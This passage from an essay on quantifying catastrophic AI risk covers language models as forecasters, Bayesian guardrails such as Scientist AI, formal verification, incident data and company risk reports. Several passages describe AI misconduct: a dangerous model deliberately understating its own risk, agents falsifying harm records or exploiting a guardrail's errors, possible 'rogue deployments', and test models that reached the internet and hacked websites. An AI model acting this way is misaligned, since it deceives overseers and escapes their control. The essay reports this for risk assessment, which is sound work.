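When the researchers instead gave a language model examples from public medical datasets and asked it to make the predictions itself, it did worse. Its predictions changed roughly as Bayes' rule requires on one dataset but not on another. These results are a good reason to have the language model supply the starting point and conventional software do the arithmetic.

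Other results are less encouraging. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, asked several language models for typical December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities. Many answers conflicted so badly with the records that a simple statistical model given two real observations did better. In psychology, the models' priors for typical correlations had little in common with those of six human researchers. The answers depended more on the language model than on the subject. All the language models tested are now old, and newer ones surely know more about the weather, but the study also found a kind of error that knowledge alone doesn't fix.

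That error is unjustified confidence. When the unknown is a proportion, a prior carries as much weight as a certain number of observations. For example, if the true share is 50%, the prior mean is 10%, and 50 of 100 real cases turn out positive, the updated estimate will fall between 10% and 50%, and the more observations the prior is worth, the closer it will stay to 10%.

| Weight of the prior, in observations | Estimate after 100 real cases |
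|---|---|
| 10 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 14% |

One of the models that Selby and colleagues tested occasionally gave priors with a weight of 1,000 or more. A hospital using such a prior would eventually notice the problem, because new patients keep providing data. There are no cases of AI catastrophe to correct a prior, so even a prior with a weight of 10 would remain almost unchanged.

### Traders who don't panic

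An earlier section described simulations in which many actors react to one another. Programmers usually write the actors' rules by hand, and a language model could replace those rules with something closer to human judgement. It is unclear whether the model would also reproduce the mistakes that cause crises.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, tested language models in a well-known laboratory experiment. Participants trade an asset whose real value they can work out, and people often bid the price far above that value until it crashes. Language models mostly kept the price near the real value, both when one model played all the traders and when different models competed. They produced only muted bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's.

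A lack of variety among simulated people can completely change a simulation's result. In a bank with 100 depositors, one might withdraw her money whatever happens, another once one person has withdrawn, a third once two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up withdrawing. If every depositor instead waits until 50 others have withdrawn, the average depositor is about as cautious as before, but nobody withdraws and the bank survives. A simulation with identical depositors would therefore miss the bank run. If bad news frightened 50 of them into withdrawing at once, the simulation would show the other 50 withdrawing in a single step.

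Henning and colleagues conclude that it is risky to rely on language models alone to reproduce human markets. Their experiment is better evidence about markets where AI systems do the trading, because the simulated traders resemble the real ones there. Such simulations may therefore be more useful for studying how AI agents fail together than for predicting how people would respond. But the results would apply only to the AI models tested, which companies replace often.

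### A hundred answers from one source

Averaging several experts helps because their errors partly cancel. If the errors of *n* experts all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Simulated experts | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
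| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

If simulated experts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, a hundred experts are hardly better than one, which is the same problem as with the reactor pumps. Experts who share errors also agree with one another, so an analyst who uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty will report a range that is too narrow. Murray and colleagues suspect that their five personas may have been too alike.

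Giving a language model a different persona may not change how it thinks. Selby and colleagues found that asking a model to play experts in different branches of psychology made no noticeable difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that when they instruct an AI forecaster to assume that AI will advance fast, it raises its estimates on all AI questions without really working out the consequences.

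Using models from different companies should help more, but those models learn from much of the same text. Metaculus found that adding more bots is not enough. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than a team of the ten best, although the many weak bots in the larger team explain at least part of the gap. Human experts also share errors because they read the same papers, but they have done different jobs and seen different attacks fail, and some of what they learned was never written down.

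### AI estimating the risk from AI

The Claude model that simulated SaferAI's experts was also one of the two AI systems whose benchmark scores defined "current" AI in the study, so it was estimating how much attackers would gain from a model like itself. One of its estimates was that such a model would slow down the most skilled attackers. A language model also helped rank the benchmark tasks by difficulty, though a human expert checked part of the ranking. Nothing suggests that these uses of language models biased the result in Claude's favour, but an assessment of a dangerous technology would normally not rely on that technology's output.

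The more ordinary worry is that the model repeats what people have written. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) drew out GPT-4's implicit beliefs by repeatedly feeding its answers back to it. Its beliefs about everyday quantities broadly resembled people's. They used the same method to find out when GPT-4 expected superhuman AI. Nobody knows the answer to that question, so a resemblance to human opinion is no sign of accuracy. If a language model puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, that figure may come from the surveys described earlier, and treating it as an independent estimate would count the same people twice. This overlap could grow over time, because published estimates become training text for later models.

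A worse possibility is that a dangerous AI model misreports on purpose. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, and harmless ones give a low estimate of their own risk 95% of the time. If dangerous models were candid and gave a low estimate only 20% of the time, a low estimate would cut the probability of danger to:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 2.3%

If they gave low estimates as often as the harmless ones did, the probability would stay at 10%, and the estimate would be worthless. Forecasting skill wouldn't help, since a more capable model would be better at choosing which answer to give. An excellent record on elections and share prices wouldn't guarantee honest risk estimates either, because a model has no incentive to mislead on those topics.

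An analyst could ask an older model that is less able to deceive, but it would also be a weaker forecaster and would have to assess a system more capable than any described in its training data. Human experts face much the same problem, though they are not a suspected source of the risk.

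## Could AI with an explicit model of the world do better?

When a language model estimates a risk at 5%, an analyst can't see which assumptions about the world produced the number. Some researchers want to build AI that states several hypotheses about how the world works, weights each one, and calculates the risk from them. Critics could then dispute a particular hypothesis or its weight, as they can dispute individual parts of a fault tree.

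### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and a dozen co-authors described one such system, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict but have no goals and take no actions of its own. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit developing it, expects it to act as a guardrail for other AI systems. An AI agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit.

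LawZero's design combines a generator, which proposes ideas, with a neutral estimator that checks them. Two features of the training are meant to avoid faults that language models have as estimators. "Contextualization" rewrites the training data to separate facts from statements about them. For example, "AI will kill everyone" might become "an author wrote that AI will kill everyone", so that the estimator learns that people hold this opinion without adopting it. "Consequence invariance" means that training gives no feedback about what the system's answers cause. With such feedback, if predicting a bank run makes one more likely, an estimator rewarded whenever its predictions came true could learn to cause bank runs by predicting them.

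The system is still unfinished. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating its core components at scale.

### The most cautious plausible hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues worked out how such a guardrail might limit risk when nobody knows which hypothesis is true, in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. If the members average their estimates of harm, the others can outweigh the member who is right. Using the highest estimate avoids this, because it can't be lower than that member's, but a large committee will usually include someone who expects disaster from everything. So the method first drops the theories that the evidence has made implausible, then uses the highest estimate among the rest.

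Each hypothesis *h* starts with a prior probability P(h). Bayes' rule updates it with the data *D*:

P(h | D) is proportional to P(h) × P(D | h)

The system keeps every hypothesis whose updated probability, or posterior, is at least some cutoff α, and uses the most pessimistic of these:

P(harm | true hypothesis) ≤ the highest P(harm | h) among the hypotheses kept

This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the system runs, if:

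α < δ × P(true hypothesis)

Bengio and colleagues' own rule sometimes keeps a few more hypotheses, with the same guarantee. The bound holds because evidence rarely counts strongly against the true hypothesis. The chance that the true hypothesis's probability ever falls below a twentieth of its prior value is at most 1 in 20.

Suppose an AI agent asks to install an update on the computers that control a power grid. The operator initially considers three hypotheses equally likely, then tests the update on a copy of the system. The numbers in this example are invented.

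| Hypothesis | Chance that the update causes a blackout | Prior | Posterior after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update is compatible | 1 in 10,000 | 1/3 | 90% |
| It has a minor conflict | 1 in 100 | 1/3 | 8% |
| It has a hidden fault | 30% | 1/3 | 2% |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.7%. With a cutoff of 0.01, all three hypotheses stay and the bound is 30%. An operator who accepts risks up to 2% would install the update based on the average but reject it based on the bound. The bound holds with a probability of at least 97%, because 0.01 is 3% of 1/3. Raising the cutoff to 0.05 removes the hidden fault and lowers the bound to 1%, but it also lowers the guaranteed probability to 85%.

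The prior matters just as much. If the operator had given the hidden fault a prior probability of 0.01 and split the rest equally, the same tests would leave it with a posterior of 0.0004. A cutoff of 0.01 would then remove it, and the bound would be 1%. If the fault were real, the true risk would be 30% and the guarantee would be void, since the cutoff is no smaller than the fault's prior. Restoring the 97% guarantee would require a cutoff just below 0.0003, which would keep the hidden fault and return the bound to 30%.

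No cutoff helps if the truth is missing from the list. Suppose an attacker has tampered with the update, making a blackout 90% likely, and the operator never considered tampering. The bound still can't exceed 30%, and more data won't necessarily expose the omission. In a version of an example from Bengio and colleagues, someone tosses a fair coin, but the system considers only two possibilities: that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. The system will keep switching between being almost certain of one and almost certain of the other.

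Even with a complete list of hypotheses, there are no past AI catastrophes to correct the prior. Suppose one hypothesis implies that the next AI model is safe and another that it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but both predict everything seen so far equally well. The evidence so far hasn't changed their relative weights, so whether the guardrail blocks the new model depends on whether the prior put the second hypothesis above the cutoff.

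### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The payouts depended on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values, so there were 1,024 hypotheses. If a payout exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous.

With a very low cutoff, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent survived but earned little. With a high cutoff, explosions were frequent, and the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. With cutoffs in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The test showed no clear practical gain from the cautious bound, even though the true hypothesis was always among the candidates. A 95% guarantee would have required a cutoff below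 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the range where the guardrail was overcautious.

Even a guardrail that used the true hypothesis allowed frequent explosions when the risk limit was 10% per action. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of an explosion.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system qualifies if it has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

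- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the unacceptable outcomes;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For an AI system that balances a power grid, the world model might consist of equations for the flow of electricity and limits on how fast demand can change. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay within a safe band, and the verifier might show that the chance of leaving it is below 1 in a million per year. Bengio and colleagues' bound could serve as the verifier when the world model is uncertain. The guarantee always applies to the world model, and it carries over to the real grid only if the model is accurate enough.

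The British government's research agency ARIA has funded the idea since mid-2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple first directed. Its original aims were to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind verified "gatekeepers", and to fund specialised AI that could work with the programme's mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the plan to fund specialised AI because general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, and he thought it would soon have most of the necessary skills.

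His successor, Ammann, also revised the goal. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into software tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, including systems for containing AI agents. This aim is much more achievable than a guarantee about AI's effects on the world, and the change is informative because people who believed in the original goal made it.

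### Proofs have become cheap

In formal verification, someone writes a precise specification of what a program must do and proves mathematically that the program does it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that this used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

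Nobody has to read those lines or trust Claude, because a separate and much simpler program checks every step. Mathematicians rely on the same kind of check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes how a small proof checker confirmed the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician found with Claude. Another project translated 1,276 textbook statements from one proof language to another. Theorem says this took about two days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand.

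A proof also avoids the limits of testing that Butler and Finelli described, because it covers every permitted input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Anthropic's guarantees cover inputs of up to 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Errors in Software") describes an image decoder bug that the project found and ordinary tests had missed. The bug appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

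However, the guarantees cover only 239 specified ways of running the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. Each proof shows that a program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that its answers are right.

Failures can also come from outside the verified part. *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses a file-compression program that AI agents had proved correct. Someone then used Claude to run it 105 million times on varied inputs and found two bugs, both in code that the proof didn't cover.

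### Specifications and world models have not

Anthropic has measured how much a specification helps an AI find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule that the software was supposed to follow. Given only the code, Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs by review and 8 by attempting informal proofs. When researchers also told it the rule, it found 20 by review and all 21 by attempting proofs.

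AI is getting better at working out such rules. Reviewing only the code, Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs. Newer models recalled many of the older bugs from their training, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model recalled. The older Claude Opus 4.5 found one of those nine. But code contains many clues to its purpose. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that even for software, designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using it.

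| | Proof about a software library | Guarantee against an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A processor's instructions and a simplified Linux | How people, companies and governments behave |
| Specification | The program finishes without crashing | No agreed definition of unacceptable harm |
| Verifier | A small program checks the proof | Has nothing to check without the other two |

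Verified software can still improve part of a risk model. In the earlier example of an attack stage with two routes, a proof that closes the first route would cut the attacker's chance of getting through from 44% to 20%. The remaining 20% comes from the other route, such as tricking an employee into giving away a password, which the proof does not cover. As some evidence that verification works in practice, Ammann cites an American military programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

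### Can anyone model society?

The most serious objection to guaranteed safe AI is that no adequate model of people and institutions exists. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting require, and can use cautious assumptions where details are unknown. This is a good answer for a power grid, because the model can allow demand to take any value between two limits without explaining why customers use electricity when they do.

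The same approach fails for questions such as whether releasing an AI model will lead to a pandemic. A cautious world model would have to include everything people might do, including making and spreading a pathogen, so the verifier could never approve a release. To rule out those actions, or give them a low probability, the modeller would need the same evidence about human behaviour that is missing now.

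Ammann hopes to extend the programme's tools to models of epidemics, the climate and the economy, but suggests that verifying these models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A computer could then show that a model's assumptions don't contradict one another, but not that they are true. Such a check would still have caught the simulated cybersecurity experts whose estimates of uplift fell as the tasks got harder. Ammann also proposes comparing the world model with new observations while a system is running. This could reveal a gradual mismatch, but might come too late for a sudden and irreversible one.

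### Defining harm and doing the calculation

A specification also has to define harm. Bengio and colleagues think developers could avoid writing a complete definition, because the system could treat different interpretations of a rule as rival hypotheses and act on the most cautious plausible one. The system would still need data on which outcomes are harmful, and they leave collecting that data to future work. Ammann lists as unsolved the related problem of how the people exposed to a risk should decide how much of it is acceptable.

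Records of harm can also be wrong. As long as the records are accurate, "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well. If an AI agent falsifies a record, the second interpretation fits better, even though it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues show that with a low enough cutoff, both interpretations remain in the set until the first falsification, so a system that counted tampering as harm could try to prevent it. But a low cutoff also makes the system reject many harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest reducing this overcaution by having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour.

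The calculation may be impossible at a realistic scale. A computer can easily go through the slot machine's 1,024 hypotheses, but a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to approximate the posterior, and cite progress on smaller problems. Finding the most cautious hypothesis is harder. In the grid example, when the hidden fault had a posterior of 0.04%, drawing 1,000 hypotheses at random from the posterior would miss it about two times in three. The guarantee holds for the exact calculation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how to correct for a network's errors or stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

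They also suggest deriving bounds from partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before they take a risk. This would require much less calculation, and no single hypothesis would have to describe the whole world correctly. The method would then resemble the written scenarios that Carpenter and colleagues proposed for underwriters, and someone would still have to decide how probable each story is.

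## How can a risk model be checked, and what decisions can it support?

Fully testing a model of AI catastrophe would require observing the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent. The 22 experts at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported on in September 2026 did not resolve this problem, but they proposed partial tests using smaller events, experiments and comparisons between models.

### How much evidence a small probability needs

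Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unrelated events a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and the first is right. Every event that happens multiplies the odds in the first forecaster's favour by 10. Every event that doesn't happen multiplies them by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The average change in the logarithm of the odds per outcome is:

0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141

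A judge therefore needs (ln 20)/0.0141, or about 210, outcomes to expect odds of 20 to 1. Even then, there is a 12% chance that none of the 210 events happens, and the record would then favour the wrong forecaster by almost 7 to 1.

If both probabilities are a hundred times smaller, the judge needs about 21,000 outcomes. A forecaster who answered 1,000 such questions a year would need about 21 years, and the outcomes would have to be independent.

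### Comparing predictions with past incidents

Analysts can backtest a risk model by checking whether it reproduces past events. This works best for exposing large overestimates of common harms. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime damage and the yearly figures don't change, reviewers can easily see that something is wrong.

The records for such a test are growing quickly. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The monitor's count for one month is higher than the database's count for all of 2025, so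 an analyst can't treat either as the true number of incidents.

An incident count depends on how much people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how often someone reports the harm. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these factors for conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

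| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harmful conversations implied by those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimated harmful conversations in total | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated share of these conversations that were harmful | 60% | 33% |

Harm appears to rise sharply in the database, mainly because two of the 2025 entries described whole populations of users or chatbots instead of single cases. The separate estimate suggests that total harm grew by about two thirds while harm per conversation fell. That estimate is also rough, because it applies OpenAI's published figures to every company's chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use was rising and the rate of harm was falling.

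A constant reporting bias cancels out when an analyst compares two years, which is an argument for relying on trends in incident counts rather than totals. But the bias may not be constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public attention inflates the counts, while growing familiarity with AI makes journalists less likely to cover each incident. If true incidents doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 and the share reported fell from 10% to 5%, the database would show 100 in both years. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to correct for attention using Google search data, and also tries to correct for the delay between an incident and its report.

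Editors' choices also affect the record. The database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that he chose to search Kosovo's local news, and he warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies.

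An analyst can calculate how much unreported incidents could change a comparison. Suppose a database lists 100 incidents with fully automated systems and 50 with supervised ones, the two kinds of system are equally common, and half of all incidents go unreported. If all 150 missing incidents involved supervised systems, automated systems would have half the incident rate of supervised ones. If they all involved automated systems, the automated rate would be five times the supervised rate. These bounds are too wide to show whether automation raises or lowers the incident rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating bounds of this kind.

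A risk model also needs the size of each loss, and reviewers disagree about that even when they read the same reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers rated the severity of 10 incidents. Their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The tracker uses language models to classify incidents, and several of them agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Using language models makes the ratings cheap and consistent, but the reviewers' agreement with each other is a low standard for judging accuracy.

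Attacks are the hardest incidents to use as evidence, although misuse is a large part of catastrophic risk. Failed attacks go unreported, so Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether AI-assisted cyberattacks were becoming more or less harmful per attempt. Participants at the workshop expected the problem to get worse because, as AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, few attacks without it will be left to serve as a baseline.

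New reporting laws will help only a little. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive, and that California's law covers only a few developers and only the most serious incidents.

### Near misses

Near misses, like the reactor precursors described earlier, are failures that could have caused harm but didn't. They show how well safeguards work. If an AI system fails 1,010 times and its safeguards catch 1,000 of the failures, the other 10, about 1%, cause harm. A company that records only the 10 harmful cases can't calculate that percentage.

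Aviation has collected such cases for decades through a confidential system run by NASA, which airlines and pilots trust more than they would a regulator. Workshop participants wanted something similar for AI, but there is not yet an agreed definition of what to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the term "incident", though its own definition includes near misses.

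Companies find some near misses only when they search their old records. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of Anthropic's August 2026 assessment, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that AI models in a company test had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted a large review.

If each incident came from a separate run, the rate was about 1 in 47,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000. Nobody can convert this rate into a probability of catastrophe without an accepted event tree, but it can still be used to refute an assumption. If a risk model had put the chance of such a hack at 1 in a million per run, the probability of three or more incidents would have been less than 1 in 2,000. An analyst would then have to revise that input, regardless of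 the rest of the model.

### Testing one step by experiment

An uplift study like those described earlier can directly test a single step in a risk model. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the study's result with the model's estimate before using the result to update the model. Otherwise the analyst has no independent evidence left for checking that step.

The size of the study needed depends on how common success is. Suppose that, in a risk model, AI raises novices' chance of completing a step from 20% to 40%. With about 80 people in each group, a standard trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rise is from 1% to 2%, the trial needs about 2,300 people in each group. The hardest steps, which do most to prevent a catastrophe, therefore need the largest and most expensive trials.

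Even if every step passes such a test, small errors in many steps can multiply into a large one, as in the first section's ten-step attack. An experiment with volunteers tests the part of the path that depends on skill, which is the part most likely to change when a developer releases a new AI model, but it can't measure how many people want to commit mass murder.

### Changing the inputs

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies a model's inputs and sees how much the estimated risk changes. If varying one input widely barely changes the estimate, measuring that input is hardly worth the money. If the estimate ranges from negligible to intolerable as the inputs vary, a single figure is not reliable enough to guide a decision.

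When several inputs change together, Shapley values divide the change in the result among them. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the analyst could change the inputs. Suppose AI triples the number of attackers and raises the damage per attack by half, so expected harm rises from $10 million to $45 million.

| Order of changes | Added by attackers | Added by damage |
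|---|---|---|
| Attackers first | $20 million | $15 million |
| Damage first | $30 million | $5 million |
| Average (Shapley value) | $25 million | $10 million |

The ranking is stable if attackers are always the larger contributor when the analyst repeats this with estimates from different groups of experts. Workshop participants suggested treating such stability as a sign of quality when there are no outcomes to check.

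A stable result in a sensitivity analysis is weak evidence that the model is right, because the analysis varies only what the model contains. In the reactor example, if the pumps fail independently, doubling one pump's failure rate doubles the chance that both fail. Allowing for shared causes raised that chance about fiftyfold. An analyst who had assumed independence would have no input for shared causes to vary, and would find the result stable despite the omission.

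### Using several models

An analyst can test such built-in assumptions by comparing models that make different ones. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting and epidemiology, where researchers average several models' results:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(model is right | data) × P(catastrophe | model)

When weather forecasters average several models, they can set the weights, P(model is right | data), from each model's daily record. For AI catastrophes, the weights would mostly be opinion. Suppose three models give yearly risks of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20. With equal weights, the average is 1.7%. If the third model gets a weight of only 1% and the others share the rest equally, the average is 0.1%. Reporting the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 is more honest than reporting either average, and it gives researchers a reason to find out why the third model is so different.

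Agreement between risk models is reassuring only if the models could have produced different results. Five models that rely on the same benchmark scores or the same experts may share the same large error.

Workshop participants thought that agreement on which safeguard works best could matter more than agreement on the size of the risk. Here are two invented models' estimates of how much three safeguards would reduce expected yearly losses.

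| Safeguard | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | $40 million | $900 million |
| Filtering answers | $25 million | $400 million |
| Training staff | $5 million | $150 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of 16 or more, but both models rank the safeguards in the same order. If the safeguards cost the same and a company can afford only one, it should choose vetting under either model. If vetting costs $100 million a year, however, it is well worth the money under Model B but not under Model A, so the company can't decide whether to buy it from the ranking alone. The ranking could also be wrong in both models. If neither includes catastrophes, both may rank first the safeguard that best prevents ordinary fraud.

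### What companies have published

The main catastrophic risk assessments that companies and their outside evaluators have published in 2026 describe the level of risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk.

| Risk | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI sabotages an organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
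| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
| AI helps people make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| AI helps people make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

A footnote gives a 50% rise in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a "very large" increase. But the company doesn't estimate that likelihood, so readers can't tell how much risk a 50% rise would add.

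METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to unpublished material when it examined Anthropic's risk rating for automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating. Outsiders can therefore test the argument behind a non-numerical rating, but they can't score the rating against events.

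In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The new assessment has the form of a quantitative model, because it breaks expected harm into three factors:

chance that misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

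Mowshowitz objects that this is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure the factors. He also doubts that ruling out the eight pathways on Anthropic's list provides much evidence about unexpected ones. He still agrees with the higher rating, because uncertainty about the model itself is enough to justify it.

The August report also shows why analysts should keep a list of their assumptions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards and downgraded its February verdict. Checking whether the filters were on was enough to discover the gap, without a catastrophe. Workshop participants wanted analysts to record the evidence for each assumption and revise the model when an assumption fails, instead of waiting for a scheduled update.

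METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that the agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which they would run without human knowledge or permission, but it gives no probability. METR also discloses that companies could withdraw silently and that it left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend or not very relevant. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill is a weaker check than one with a legal right of access.

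Some companies consult outside experts while building their risk models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one such company a score of 25% for outside validation because it had consulted experts but they had not reviewed the finished risk models. Government institutes have focused on testing what AI models can do rather than estimating risk.

### False precision and hidden guesses

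There is a good case for avoiding numbers. Workshop participants warned that a more detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when its inputs are poor. Officials given a result such as "3.7% a year" may compare it with a 4% limit, even if the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. A minister reading a summary may also see the figure without its caveats.

Describing a risk in vague words avoids false precision, but the description is still a guess. Nobody can tell whether Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" meant that the risk had risen by a tenth or a hundredfold. Murray and colleagues argue that predictions using words such as "significantly" are so hard to prove wrong that analysts learn little from making them.

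Climate scientists give words for probability fixed meanings, but their scale would need additional terms for very low probabilities to be useful for catastrophic AI risk. The lowest term used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%, so it would put a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe in the same class as a 1-in-a-billion chance.

The broad numerical bands described in the first section largely address both complaints, because they avoid false precision but still allow a critic to say which bound is wrong.

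### Matching the estimate to the decision

How good an estimate has to be depends on what someone wants to do with it.

| Decision | What the estimate must get right | Can current risk models do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Where to look for missing safeguards | The steps and how they connect | Often |
| Which of two equally costly safeguards to choose | Which one reduces the risk more | Sometimes, if different models agree |
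| Whether a safeguard is worth its cost | The size of the reduction | Only if the whole range of estimates points the same way |
| Whether a risk is above a limit | A trustworthy lower bound | Perhaps for common harms such as fraud |
| Whether a risk is below a limit | A trustworthy upper bound | No |

The last two rows differ because missing scenarios can only add to the total. Missing scenarios therefore don't undermine the kind of claim that Murray and colleagues hope to support, such as 90% confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion if an AI model scores above a certain level. But they do undermine a claim that the damage will stay below a limit, which is what a developer has to show if it wants to release an AI model.

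Suppose a regulator allows a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and a developer shows convincingly that its listed scenarios add up to no more than 1 in 50,000. The unlisted scenarios must then add up to no more than 8 in 100,000. By the rule of three, four years without a catastrophe give an upper limit of about 0.75 a year on their rate, more than 9,000 times what is allowed. More work on the listed scenarios would not lower that limit.

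A regulator can still enforce requirements that don't depend on an estimate of total risk, such as working filters or a shutdown system that inspectors can test. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and finance, combine fixed requirements with probabilistic assessment. A risk model can help decide which requirements matter most, because ranking them doesn't require an upper bound on total risk.
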